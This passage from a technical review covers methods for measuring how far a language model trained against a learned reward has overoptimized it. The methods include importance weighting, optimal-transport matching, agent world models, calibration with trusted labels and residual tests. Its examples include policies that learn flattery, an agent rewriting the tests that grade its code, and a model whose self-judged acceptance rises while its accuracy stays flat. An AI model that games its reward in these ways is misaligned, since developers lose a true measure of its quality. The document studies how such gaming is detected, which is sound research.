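The three-response example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the only recorded feature is whether a response is free of filler, so that padded and flattering responses look alike. The old policy produced such responses 40% of the time and the new policy does so 50% of the time, which gives them a weight of only 1.25. The effective sample size is now about 96% of the log. But almost all of the logged responses in this group are padded, with a reward of 0.6, so the estimate is 0.69 instead of 0.504. The embedding omits the difference that training exploited, and because the mean weight is still close to 1, checking it would not reveal the error.

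*Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao et al., 2025) applies the same idea to generated text by sharing each logged reward among similar sentences. How well this works depends on whether sentences counted as similar have similar rewards.

### How well the estimates match live experiments

Gilotte and colleagues compared offline estimates with 39 live A/B tests at Criteo, which covered a few hundred billion recommendations. For each test, they used the control group's log to estimate how much the new policy would change a click-based measure, then compared the estimate with the change measured in the test. Criteo's system records the probability of every ranking it shows, so they had exact logging probabilities. They ruled out estimators without a cap because the confidence intervals would have been too wide to support any decision, and they set the cap at 100.

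Gilotte and colleagues also tried clipping followed by self-normalization, which assumes that rewards are about the same for the clipped and unclipped parts of the new policy's behavior. They show how this assumption can fail using a shop where 10% of customers are registered and bring in 10 units each, while the rest bring in 1. A new policy raises the figure for registered customers to 12. It also changes their recommendations the most, so clipping removes 30% of their weight and none of the other customers'. The self-normalized estimate is 1.8 units per customer, below the old policy's average of 1.9, although the new policy's true average is 2.1. They therefore proposed normalizing separately within groups of similar expected reward or for each context.

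| Estimator | Correlation with live result | Real improvements missed | Predicted improvements that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped | −0.15 ± 0.35 | 64% | 28% |
| Clipped, normalized overall | 0.24 ± 0.18 | 33% | 47% |
| Clipped, normalized within groups | 0.36 ± 0.22 | 28% | 53% |
| Clipped, normalized per context | 0.49 ± 0.13 | 16% | 56% |

Clipping alone consistently underestimated new policies, and since more of them had succeeded than failed, its correlation with the live results was negative. Normalizing for each context was clearly better and missed few improvements. But its correlation with the live results was 0.49, which accounts for only about a quarter of their variation, and almost half of the improvements it predicted weren't real. Some of the disagreement must come from noise in the live tests. On the other hand, Gilotte and colleagues evaluated the best estimators,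 which they had proposed themselves, on only 39 cases from one company's tests. The evidence supports using such estimates to choose which policies to test live, but not to replace the live test.

They regarded a missed improvement as worse than a false alarm, which only wastes the time spent on a live test. For a developer worried about overoptimization, the false alarm is worse. The new policy may favor a response that is worse than average, and normalization then hides the decline. In the three-response example, clipping at 5 and normalizing gives about 0.70 in a large log, close to the starting policy's 0.712 and far above the new policy's true value of 0.504.

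Other researchers can't repeat the Criteo comparison because its data is private. In *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020) released public logs from several policies that ran on the same Japanese fashion site, ZOZOTOWN. Researchers can use one policy's log to estimate another's click rate, then check the estimate against the other policy's own log. Saito and Joachims did this with 100,000 records and 240 items, using the log of a policy that picked items at random to evaluate one that had learned from clicks. Their embedding method beat IPS in about 80% of resampled logs when it selected features automatically. Without this selection it did about as well as IPS, as did the other methods they tried. This is an easy case for coverage, since the random policy shows every item and no weight can exceed 240.

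Work from 2025 and 2026 also uses these estimators inside live experiments. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) shows that accounting for the overlap between the two policies makes an A/B test more precise, because records from either group can then inform both estimates. In *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026) note that two offline estimates from the same log tend to err in the same direction, so comparing them cancels part of the error. They propose an estimator that creates this correlation between errors in A/B tests.

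In the three-response example, the policy trained at a penalty of 0.10 has a true value 0.196 higher than the heavily trained policy. The standard error of the IPS difference between them is 0.083 with two separate logs of 100 records each, but 0.054 with one shared log of 100. Choosing the better of two versions can therefore be easier than measuring either one accurately.

An experimenter can also choose the logging policy to suit the comparison. *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (2026) derives the logging policy and baseline correction that together minimize the variance of the estimated difference. The method gives no weight to actions that both policies take equally often, since they can't contribute to the difference. It fits both components on older data and fixes them before the experiment begins. In the example, a much simpler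 change would help, which is to raise the share of flattering responses in the log from 2% to 10%. Their weight would fall from 24.5 to 4.9, and the chance that 100 records contain none would fall from 13% to about 1 in 38,000. However, five times as many people would get a flattering answer while the developer collected the log.

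## Why reweighting fails on long text and which repairs help

In the three-response example, each of the three kinds of response has one importance weight. A real log contains individual texts, often hundreds of words long, and their weights are far more uneven.

### A ratio for every token

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The importance weight is therefore a product too:

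$$w(x,y)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. Under the old policy, each ratio averages 1, but its square averages more than 1 wherever the policies differ. Suppose the old policy gives two possible tokens a 50% chance each and the new one gives them 55% and 45%. The ratios are 1.1 and 0.9, and the mean squared ratio is 1.01. If all $T$ tokens are independent choices like this one, the mean squared weight of the whole response is $1.01^T$, and the effective sample size of a large log is the number of records divided by $1.01^T$.

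| Mean squared ratio | Roughly equivalent shift from 50–50 | 20 tokens | 100 tokens | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0004 | 51–49 | 99% | 96% | 82% |
| 1.0036 | 53–47 | 93% | 70% | 17% |
| 1.01 | 55–45 | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1.02 | 57–43 | 67% | 14% | 0.005% |

With responses of 500 tokens and a per-token mean squared ratio of 1.01, a log of 5,000 responses has an effective sample size of about 35. At 1.02 the effective sample size falls to 0.25, which in practice means that a single record dominates the estimate. The mean raw weight, which helped detect the missing flattery in the shorter example, is no longer a useful check. At 1.02 its standard error with 5,000 records is about 2, too large to tell whether the mean is close to 1.

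Real tokens aren't independent. Many are almost certain under both policies, which differ mainly in a few choices. The calculation still shows that a change too small to notice in any one token can leave a large log with a small effective sample size.

### A benchmark with five policies

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested weighting on chatbot text, using five policies' answers to 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B. The other four were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a changed system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a policy that deliberately gave confusing, low-quality answers. GPT-5 scored every response to provide trusted labels, the expensive judgments used as the standard for cheaper ones. GPT-4.1 nano also scored every response, at about a sixteenth of the cost.

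The researchers computed the weights using teacher forcing, which means running a finished response through a model and recording the probability of each token. They dropped 39 prompts with missing or faulty probabilities, leaving 4,961. They then ran 13 estimators with five sample sizes, five shares of trusted labels and 50 random seeds.

| Estimator | Pairs of policies in the right order | Best policy identified |
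|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 20% |
| Self-normalized weights | 38% | 9% |
| Stabilized weights | 47% | 19% |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | 78% | 46% |
| Doubly robust, stabilized weights | 91% | 81% |
| New responses with calibrated scores, no weights | 92% | 84% |

Self-normalized weighting did worse than guessing. The doubly robust estimators did well because they include scores for new responses from each policy. Those scores alone did slightly better, as the last row shows, because the weights added noise.

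Stabilization replaces the raw weights with a smoother set. It fits one curve that rises with the cheap judge's score and one that falls, then mixes the two, optionally with a constant weight of 1, to minimize variance. This raised the effective sample size for the three altered policies from below 1% to between 82% and 95%. The rankings stayed close to chance, although Landesberg and Narayan had expected them to improve.

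Much of this happens because nearly even weights hardly change the logged average, whichever policy they are supposed to represent. When weights average 1, the weighted average differs from the plain logged average by the covariance of weights and rewards, which can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. For the unhelpful policy, an effective sample size of 85% means that the weights have a standard deviation of about 0.43. Rewards between 0 and 1 that average 0.75, roughly the level of the logging policy, also have a standard deviation of at most 0.43. The weighted estimate therefore can't fall below about 0.57, while Landesberg and Narayan put the policy's value at about 0.48 after correcting the cheap scores. The other four policies all have values near 0.75, so the logged average is nearly right for each. That is how stabilization could cut their typical error from 0.160 to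 0.025 without helping to rank them.

Even for the identical copy, whose weights should all be exactly 1, the raw effective sample size was only 26%. The measured probabilities were slightly wrong, and multiplying the ratios for each token compounded the errors. In a 500-token response, independent errors of about 5% in each ratio would be enough to cause this. Landesberg and Narayan blame rounding differences and variation between calls to the hosting service. They found only one hosting company with reliable teacher forcing for open models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't offer it for their chat models. A developer can avoid part of this problem by recording probabilities as its own model generates text.

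Landesberg and Narayan used GPT-5 in place of people throughout. They varied the random seed, the prompt and the model, but didn't train any policy further against a learned reward. Their benchmark shows that weighting fails under ordinary changes of model or prompt, but not how well any of the estimators would work under overoptimization.

### The coverage bound

Even with exact probabilities, precision has a limit. Choose any set of responses that the new policy favors. Landesberg and Narayan prove that the standard error of a weighted estimate satisfies

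$$\mathrm{SE}\;\ge\;\sigma\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}}\cdot\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$$

- $\alpha$ is the share of the new policy's responses that fall in the set, and $\beta$ is the old policy's share.
- $n$ is the number of logged records, so about $\beta n$ of them fall in the set.
- $\sigma$ is the smallest standard deviation, anywhere in the set, of the reward for a fixed prompt and response. It measures noise in the ratings.
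- $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two policies spread their responses within the set. It is zero if they differ only in how often they enter it.

If the weights within the set are equal, the average reward there has a standard error of at least $\sigma/\sqrt{\beta n}$. That average makes up a share $\alpha$ of the estimate, which gives the middle factor. Uneven weights divide the effective sample size within the set by $1+\chi^2$, which gives the last factor.

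In the three-response example, if the set is flattery, then $\alpha=0.49$ and $\beta=0.02$. With 100 records and a standard deviation of 0.3 between ratings of the same response, the standard error is at least $0.3\times0.49/\sqrt{2}=0.10$. Rating 100 responses from the new policy would give a standard error of 0.04.

The bound applies to estimates that use the correct weights. Stabilized weights can give a smaller standard error, but only because they pull the estimate toward the logged average.

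To measure coverage, Landesberg and Narayan compute each response's average negative log probability per token under the new policy. They set a cutoff that 90% of the new policy's own responses pass, so $\alpha=0.9$. They then estimate $\beta$ as the share of logged responses that pass the same cutoff. If this share is below 70%, they advise against relying on the log. They chose the 70% threshold for detecting differences of about 0.02 with 5,000 records.

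| New policy | Raw effective sample size | Coverage | Factor by which the bound inflates the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 26% | 80% | 1.9 |
| Changed system prompt | 0.6% | 49% | 60.5 |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 19% | 23.8 |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 26% | 37.6 |

Only the copy passes the 70% coverage threshold. Of the other three policies, the one with a changed prompt has the best coverage but the worst error factor. With $\alpha=0.9$, coverage of 49% inflates the error by a factor of only 1.3, and coverage of 19% by 2.1. If the factors in the table follow the bound, nearly all of the remaining inflation comes from $\chi^2$, which the coverage figure doesn't measure. A policy could pass the threshold and still be impossible to evaluate by weighting.

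The diagnostic can also miss a new exploit. Suppose training leaves 90% of a policy's behavior unchanged and adds an exploit in the other 10%. The logged responses still look typical of the new policy, so coverage stays near 90% even though the log contains no example of the exploit.

### Matching responses by meaning

One repair gives up exact probabilities and compares responses by similarity. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, start with human-labeled responses from an old policy and unlabeled ones from a new policy. An embedding model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings usually lie close together. The estimate has the same form as the doubly robust one:

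$$V_{\text{OT}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat r(\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\big(r_i-\hat r(x_i,y_i)\big)$$

The first term averages a cheap judge's scores over $N$ new responses, which are marked with tildes. The second term corrects those scores using the judge's errors on $n$ logged responses. The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1.

They come from optimal transport, the problem of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost, where cost grows with distance. Here the method chooses the weights that make the log cheapest to move onto the new responses. Since the weights are free to vary, the cheapest plan links every new response to its nearest logged neighbor, and a logged response's weight is the share of new responses linked to it. (Xiang and colleagues smooth the plan to speed up the computation, so several neighbors can share a link.)

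The estimate provably converges to the true value under two main assumptions. Logged responses must exist near every kind of response the new policy produces, and the judge's error must change smoothly, so that nearby responses have similar errors. If the judge becomes accurate everywhere, the weights no longer matter. Convergence can be slow because one term in the error shrinks as $n^{-1/d_0}$, where $n$ is the number of labels and $d_0$ is roughly the number of independent directions in which the embedded responses vary. With ten such directions, halving that term takes about a thousand times as many labels.

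Xiang and colleagues tested the method on human preferences from Chatbot Arena and RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. A policy's value was the share of comparisons it won against a pool of other models. The judge was a majority vote of several language models, each with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The table gives the mean absolute error over ten runs. Prediction-powered inference applies the same correction but weights all logged responses equally. The last column uses a single judge with 671 billion parameters and no human labels.

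| Policy evaluated | Doubly robust | Prediction-powered inference | OTROPE | DeepSeek-V3.1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.130 | 0.124 | 0.029 | 0.153 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.093 | 0.108 | 0.013 | 0.228 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.088 | 0.159 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human answers | 0.123 | 0.097 | 0.066 | 0.164 |

OTROPE had the lowest average error in every row, and also when the small judges were combined in another way. The improvement is clear for the two GPT models but less dependable for the others. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, the error had a standard deviation of 0.083 across runs, almost as large as its mean. Token probabilities weren't available, so the doubly robust baseline used weights estimated by a classifier, and the comparison doesn't show how OTROPE performs against exact weights.

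In another test, Xiang and colleagues replaced the embedding model with simple statistics of words and word pairs. OTROPE still had the lowest or joint lowest error in three of four cases. This is some evidence of robustness, but it also suggests that the judges' errors in these data varied with coarse features such as topic or vocabulary. An exploit may differ from a good answer much more subtly.

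In the three-response example, the learned reward can serve as the cheap judge for evaluating the heavily trained policy, which has a true value of 0.504 and a learned value of 0.862.

| Situation | Estimate |
|---|---|
| The log contains flattery, and the embedding separates it from other responses | 0.50 |
| The log contains flattery, but the embedding places it among padded responses | 0.85 |
| The log contains no flattery, and its nearest neighbors are padded responses | 0.87 |

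When its assumptions hold, the method works very well here, even with only two labeled flattering responses, because together they receive the 49% weight that flattery has in the new policy. If the embedding doesn't distinguish flattery from padding, 38 padded responses dilute the two flattering ones and almost erase the correction. If the log has no flattery, the method uses the judge's error on padded responses, which is zero, so it makes no correction for flattery.

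Neither failure shows in the weights, since they always sum to 1. To help catch flattery that is missing from the logged responses, a developer could have people rate new responses that are unusually far from every logged one. This check would still miss an exploit that lies close to good responses.

### Refitting the reward model

Weights can also improve the learned reward itself. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, train a policy for a while, then refit the reward model on the original comparisons. Each pair of responses $y$ and $y'$ gets the weight

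$$w=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\pi_0(y'\mid x)}$$

The refitted model should be more accurate on the kinds of pairs the current policy would produce. Training then continues against the refitted model, without new labels. The KL penalty now measures distance from the current policy instead of the starting one, because the new reward model should be most reliable near the current policy. In theory, the weights matter most when a reward model is too simple to fit people's preferences everywhere, so that improving its accuracy on some pairs reduces its accuracy on others.

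As in the 2022 overoptimization experiments, a larger reward model stood in for people. In a summarization task, a 1-billion-parameter model trained in the usual way beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, averaged over three runs, compared with 73.6% with two refits. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 80.5% to 89.6% on the same task, but only from 66.1% to 69.5% on chatbot instructions. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, the smaller model's win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

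The weights probably produced little of this gain. A pair's weight is the product of the weights of two long responses, so it has even higher variance than the weight of a single response. Ackermann and colleagues therefore cap each weight at 10 and raise the result to the power 0.001. As a result, the refit treats all pairs almost equally. A pair that is a million times likelier under the new policy gets a weight of 1.002, and one that is a million times less likely gets 0.986.

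Their ablation, with a single run per setting on the summarization task, suggests the same thing. Ordinary training won 59.6% of comparisons, and changing the reference point of the KL penalty alone raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one refit and 71.7% with two. Some of the remaining gain could come from fitting a second reward model that makes different mistakes. A refit with equal weights would test this, but the ablation doesn't include one.

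Reweighting can't help with an exploit that appears in none of the comparisons. If a few comparisons include it, unflattened weights would give them more influence on the reward model. In the example, however, flattening reduces the weight of a pair with one flattering and one accurate response from about 20 to 1.002. Similarity is less of an obstacle than it is for OTROPE, because a reward model takes the text as input and can learn a subtle difference if the labels reflect it. The method can't correct label error, since it reuses the same labels. It also produces a new training target rather than an estimate of the policy's value, so the developer still has to measure the gap.

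### Simulating an agent's environment

Reweighting works even worse for agents, language models that act over many turns (for example, searching a shopping site and clicking on products), because their weights multiply over every token of every action. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) avoids weights. Its method uses logged episodes to train a world model, which predicts what an agent will see after each action, what reward it will get and whether the episode will end. The new agent then acts inside this simulation, and the estimate is its average total predicted reward.

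The world model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until it has a vector that represents the whole next observation, such as a web page. Generating the page as a whole avoids the errors that build up when a model generates it token by token. While removing the noise, the procedure also steers the vector toward pages on which the new agent's later actions would be more probable.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks covering question answering, science tasks, household tasks and shopping. They made five versions of each agent that acted randomly 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time, and ran them in the real environments to find their true ranking. They compared this with the estimated ranking using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The world model averaged 0.82 over six comparisons and never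 fell below 0.67. Unnormalized importance weighting averaged −0.61 and the doubly robust estimator averaged −0.15. The episode weights spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude.

Most of these comparisons rank only five versions, so the uncertainty is large. In the weakest case, the 95% interval runs from −0.91 to 1.00. The versions are also fairly easy to rank when they differ in how often they act at random. Rank correlation doesn't show whether the estimated values are right, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and measuring the gap between learned and true value requires more than a ranking. The steering could bias the values, because a real web page depends on what the agent did, not on what would be convenient for its next action. But the steering does help with ranking, since the correlation on the shopping benchmark fell from 0.90 to 0.30 without it.

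If an agent learns to rewrite the tests that grade its code, and no logged agent did this, the world model has to extrapolate what happens next. It is designed to keep simulated observations close to logged ones, so it would probably simulate the consequences of an ordinary edit. The reward predictor is also trained on the log and can make the same extrapolation errors as any reward model.

An exploit that resembles good behavior is more likely to be detected if it appears in the log. Liu and colleagues point out that two observations that differ only by a negation may be close together in a general-purpose embedding yet lead to very different outcomes. They therefore train their own encoder on the logged episodes to help it separate observations that lead to different results. OTROPE uses an off-the-shelf embedding without this training.

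### Where reweighting still works

The weights remain usable when the policy changes only slightly. In the table of token ratios, a shift from 50–50 to 53–47 at every token still leaves an effective sample size of 17% of the log for 500-token responses. A developer could use reweighting to compare two neighboring checkpoints, but not the first and last checkpoints of a long run.

Best-of-$n$ sampling is easier to reweight. If $F$ is the share of the old policy's responses to a prompt that score lower than the logged one, the logged response has a weight of $nF^{\,n-1}$. Estimating $F$ requires scores for several responses to each prompt, but no token probabilities, and no weight exceeds $n$. The effective sample size is a fraction $(2n-1)/n^2$ of the log, or 44% for $n=4$ and 12% for $n=16$. At $n=32$, the KL divergence from the old policy is about 2.5 nats, the same as for the 55–45 policy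 over 500 tokens, but the effective sample size is 6% of the log instead of 0.7%. True labels for old responses can therefore show the start of an overoptimization curve, but at $n=1{,}000$ the effective sample size is only 0.2% of the log.

Weights are also manageable when the policy makes one choice from a short list and an unchanged language model writes the text. Suppose the policy picks a prompt $a$ for context $x$, and the language model then writes $y$ with probability $p(y\mid x,a)$. The text cancels:

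$$w=\frac{\pi(a\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,a)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,a)}=\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}$$

If the old policy picks among 10 prompts at random, no weight exceeds 10, however long the responses are. With 1,000 prompts, a weight can reach 1,000. In simulations by Kiyohara and colleagues, policies trained with ordinary importance weighting did much worse once there were 500 or more prompts. Their own method, which shares rewards among similar sentences, did better with 500 records and 1,000 prompts than the alternatives did with 8,000 records. They also had a language model write film descriptions using one of 1,000 prompts, with a simulator trained on film ratings in place of users. Their method's improvement over descriptions written without a prompt was about five times the other methods' average.

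*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) applied reweighting to data from seven students, who used a health coach built on a language model and rated 280 of its 350 responses. At each turn, the system chose one of eight actions, which paired a tool option (searching the web, running code, sending an email or using no tool) with a concise or detailed style. Ozolcer and Bae estimated how four other rules for choosing actions would have performed, using a total reward that combined ratings, tool success and a measure of engagement.

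| Rule | Estimated total reward | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Always use a tool | 0.304 | 0.001 to 0.524 |
| Simple triggers, adjusted for health literacy | 0.113 | −0.016 to 0.284 |
| Never use a tool | 0.044 | −0.045 to 0.198 |
| Simple triggers | 0.006 | −0.111 to 0.174 |

With few actions to choose from, Ozolcer and Bae had few extreme weights. They capped weights at 50, and at most 0.29% reached the cap. But they had to reconstruct the logging probabilities from the data, and the estimates for the choice of tool had an average calibration error of 0.157. An error of that size can double a weight even when few weights reach the cap. They also had to correct for missing ratings, because users were more likely to rate some turns than others.

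The intervals overlap, and they may be too narrow, since the calculation resampled sessions and several came from the same person. The ranking also depends on the reward. Always using a tool came first on the combined reward, which weighted its parts differently for people with high and low health literacy. It came last on the unweighted measure of tool success and engagement, scoring 0.229 compared with 0.328 for never using a tool. The estimates suggest that constant tool use lowered satisfaction by 1.4 standard deviations among users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. There were seven people in four groups, so this estimate may describe one or two individuals.

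Ozolcer and Bae evaluate one turn at a time and don't claim to measure how a rule affects later turns. Their method also requires the language model to stay unchanged. If the developer retrained the model, the text would no longer cancel from the weight, and ratings of the old responses would be little help in evaluating the new ones.

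## Testing the learned reward on a small sample of trusted labels

Reusing old logs matters most when a new policy is hard to try out. A language model developer can easily generate new responses and lacks only reliable judgments of them. Landesberg and Narayan therefore treat evaluation as a missing-label problem. Every response has an easily obtained proxy score, a few also have a trusted label, and the developer wants to estimate what the average label would be if every response had one.

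### Calibrating the cheap scores

Their recommended procedure has five steps:

1. Sample responses from the trained policy on a representative set of prompts.
2. Score all of them with the reward model or a cheap judge.
3. Collect trusted labels for a random part of them.
4. Fit a calibration curve $f$ that converts a score $S$ into the label $Y$ to expect at that score.
5. Average $f(S)$ over all responses, then add the average of $Y-f(S)$ over the labeled ones.

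Step 4 uses isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the score rises. The algorithm sorts the labeled responses by score. Wherever a group of responses has a lower average label than the group just below it in score, the algorithm merges the two and gives both their combined average. It repeats this until no drops remain.

Suppose the developer in the three-response example has many labels for the starting policy's responses. Learned rewards of 0.60, 0.78 and 0.95 correspond to average labels of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.20. Isotonic regression doesn't let the calibrated score fall as the learned reward rises, so it gives accurate and flattering responses the same score, 0.781. The average calibrated score is then 0.712, which equals the starting policy's true value because isotonic regression preserves the mean of the labels it fits.

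The same curve estimates the heavily trained policy's value at 0.779, but its true value is 0.504. The estimate is closer than the raw learned value of 0.862, but the curve still scores flattery nearly as high as accuracy. If the developer fits a new curve to labels for the trained policy's responses, the algorithm merges all three groups into a flat line at 0.504. The average is now right, and the flat line shows that a higher learned reward no longer indicates a better response.

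### The correction and where its labels come from

With $N$ scored responses, of which $n$ have labels, step 5 computes

$$V_{\text{PPI}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(S_j)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i-f(S_i)\big)$$

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a growing literature that applies it to AI evaluation. Most of this work assumes that earlier results don't influence which responses get labels. If a developer uses the results of each batch to choose which responses to label next, the usual confidence intervals no longer apply.

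The correction also assumes that the labeled responses come from the policy under evaluation. Xiang and colleagues show that labels from an older policy give an unbiased estimate only if the score's average error is the same under both policies. Training against the score tends to change this error. In the example, correcting with labels for the starting policy's responses lowers the estimate only from 0.862 to 0.859. With labels for the new policy's responses, the same formula gives 0.504 on average.

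Even with the right labels, an overoptimized learned reward can make the estimate less precise. With 50 exact labels for the trained policy's responses, averaging the labels gives a standard error of 0.042. Adding the raw learned reward to the formula raises this to 0.054, because that reward is now high where the labels are low. A later variant, PPI++, multiplies the learned reward by a tuning factor in both terms. A factor of 1 gives the original estimator, and 0 gives the plain average of the labels. The best factor here is about −3.3, which cuts the standard error to 0.011. A negative factor is a warning that higher learned rewards predict lower labels.

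### The residual test

Landesberg and Narayan also use trusted labels to check whether an existing calibration curve still works for a new policy. Define the residual as $Y-f(S)$. Because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[Y]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[f(S)]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[Y-f(S)]$$

The left side is the policy's value measured by the trusted labels minus the value predicted from the calibrated scores. The mean residual under the policy is therefore the negative of the score-only estimate's bias. This holds for any policy, judge and curve. If $f$ is the raw learned reward and the trusted labels are correct, the mean residual is $-G(\pi)$, the negative of the gap.

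To run the test, the developer labels a random sample of the policy's responses and divides the mean residual by its standard error. The sample must not include labels used to fit the curve. Isotonic regression preserves the mean of those labels, so their residuals always average zero and the test can't fail. (For the same reason, Landesberg and Narayan compute each residual in step 5 from a curve fitted without that response.) Reusing a small sample to improve a judge causes a similar problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes developers who tuned a judge on 10 cases and ended up with one that fitted those cases rather than human judgment in general.

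For the heavily trained policy, the residuals of the raw learned reward average −0.358 and have a standard deviation of 0.385. With 50 labels, the standard error is 0.054, so the average is 6.6 standard errors below zero. The old calibration curve has a smaller bias, 0.275, but its residuals also vary less, so 50 labels are enough to detect the bias almost as clearly.

Small gaps are much harder to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about $n=7.85\,(\sigma/\delta)^2$ labels, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the residuals. With $\sigma=0.385$, this gives:

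| Labels | Gap detected with 80% probability |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.15 |
| 200 | 0.08 |
| 465 | 0.05 |
| 2,900 | 0.02 |

The spread may be smaller early in training. In the example, the gap reaches 0.05 when about 9% of responses flatter, and detecting it at that point takes about 150 exact labels. If ratings of the same response vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, detecting the gap takes about 430 labels.

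Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy, which is enough to catch a large failure. A policy that passes with 50 labels could still have a gap of 0.1, so the developer should report the confidence interval along with the verdict.

### Results on the chatbot benchmark

Landesberg and Narayan tested calibration on the benchmark of five chatbot policies where importance weighting failed. They fitted the curve to labels for the logging policy's responses and applied it to all five policies. The table shows averages over different sample sizes and shares of labeled responses.

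| Scores | Typical error | 95% intervals containing the truth | Pairs of policies in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.083 | 0% | 91% |
| Calibrated | 0.022 | about 95% | 92% |
| Calibrated, allowing for length | 0.026 | about 95% | 94% |

Calibration improved the ranking only modestly, since the raw scores already put 91% of pairs in the right order. Much of the improvement came from letting the curve depend on response length, because judges often favor long answers regardless of quality. Calibration improved the estimated values more. With thousands of responses, the intervals around the raw averages were very narrow but centered on the wrong values, and none contained the true value in 50 repetitions.

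Calibrating the scores isn't enough to make the intervals reliable. When Landesberg and Narayan treated the fitted curve as exact, the intervals contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time. To reach about 95%, they resampled the data 2,000 times, refitted the curve each time and included the residual correction. They left the deliberately unhelpful policy out of the error and interval figures, so those figures describe policies for which the curve was expected to hold.

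The residual test flagged that policy and passed the other three new ones. The policy's mean residual was −0.31, where scores range from 0 to 1, so the calibrated scores greatly overstated its quality. It ranked last even with the overstated scores. Landesberg and Narayan advise against reporting an absolute value for a policy that fails the test, unless the developer recalibrates on labels for that policy. In a separate test on code, GPT-4o-mini judged its own programs and the mean residual was −0.065, which suggests that it favored its own work.

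With labels for 5% of the logging policy's 5,000 responses, calibrated scores ordered 99% of pairs correctly. Evaluating all five policies cost \$4.05, compared with \$55 for labeling everything. The \$4.05 excludes the residual tests, which would add \$0.44 to \$1.76 for 50 to 200 labels on each of the other four policies.

### When good answers become more or less common

An older method, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test, uses only yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose a judge accepts a share $p$ of all answers, a share $a$ of the good ones and a share $b$ of the bad ones. The true share of good answers is then

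$$\theta=\frac{p-b}{a-b}$$

Landesberg and Narayan compared this method with their calibrated scores on about 10,000 pairs of chatbot responses. When the labeled and unlabeled data had the same mix of winners, calibration had a typical error of 0.004, compared with 0.061 for the other method. Turning a continuous score into a verdict discards information, and dividing by $a-b$, which was only about 0.4, magnifies small errors.

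The older method did better when the first response's win rate differed between the labeled data and the test data. The first response won 51% of the comparisons in the test data. When it won 30% in the labeled data, the calibrated estimate was 0.14 too low, and when it won 70%, the estimate was 0.14 too high. The older method's bias stayed below 0.007. A calibration curve gives the chance that an answer with a given score is good, and that chance depends on how common good answers are. The rates $a$ and $b$ separately describe how the judge treats good answers and bad answers, so they can stay the same when the share of good answers changes.

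This advantage is useful when a developer has old labels from an easier or harder set of prompts. Whether it survives training against the judge depends on whether $a$ and $b$ do. Testing that requires an experiment that the chatbot benchmark didn't include.

### Policies trained against their judge

Zhou (2026) ran such an experiment in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. A 4-billion-parameter language model answered grade-school mathematics problems and judged its own answers without seeing the solutions. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. A program compared the final answers with the correct ones, but Zhou did not use its results in training. To leave room for errors, Zhou made the model answer in a format that suppressed step-by-step reasoning.

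After two rounds, the judge's acceptance rate had risen from 72% to 94%, while accuracy had stayed near 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, with the same data and algorithm, accuracy rose slightly and the judge's acceptance rate did not become inflated. The inflation therefore came from using the judge's verdicts as the reward, not from the data or algorithm.

Before training, the judge accepted 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones; after training, it accepted 91% of wrong ones. A developer who put the rates from before training into the Rogan–Gladen formula would estimate the trained model's accuracy at 92%.

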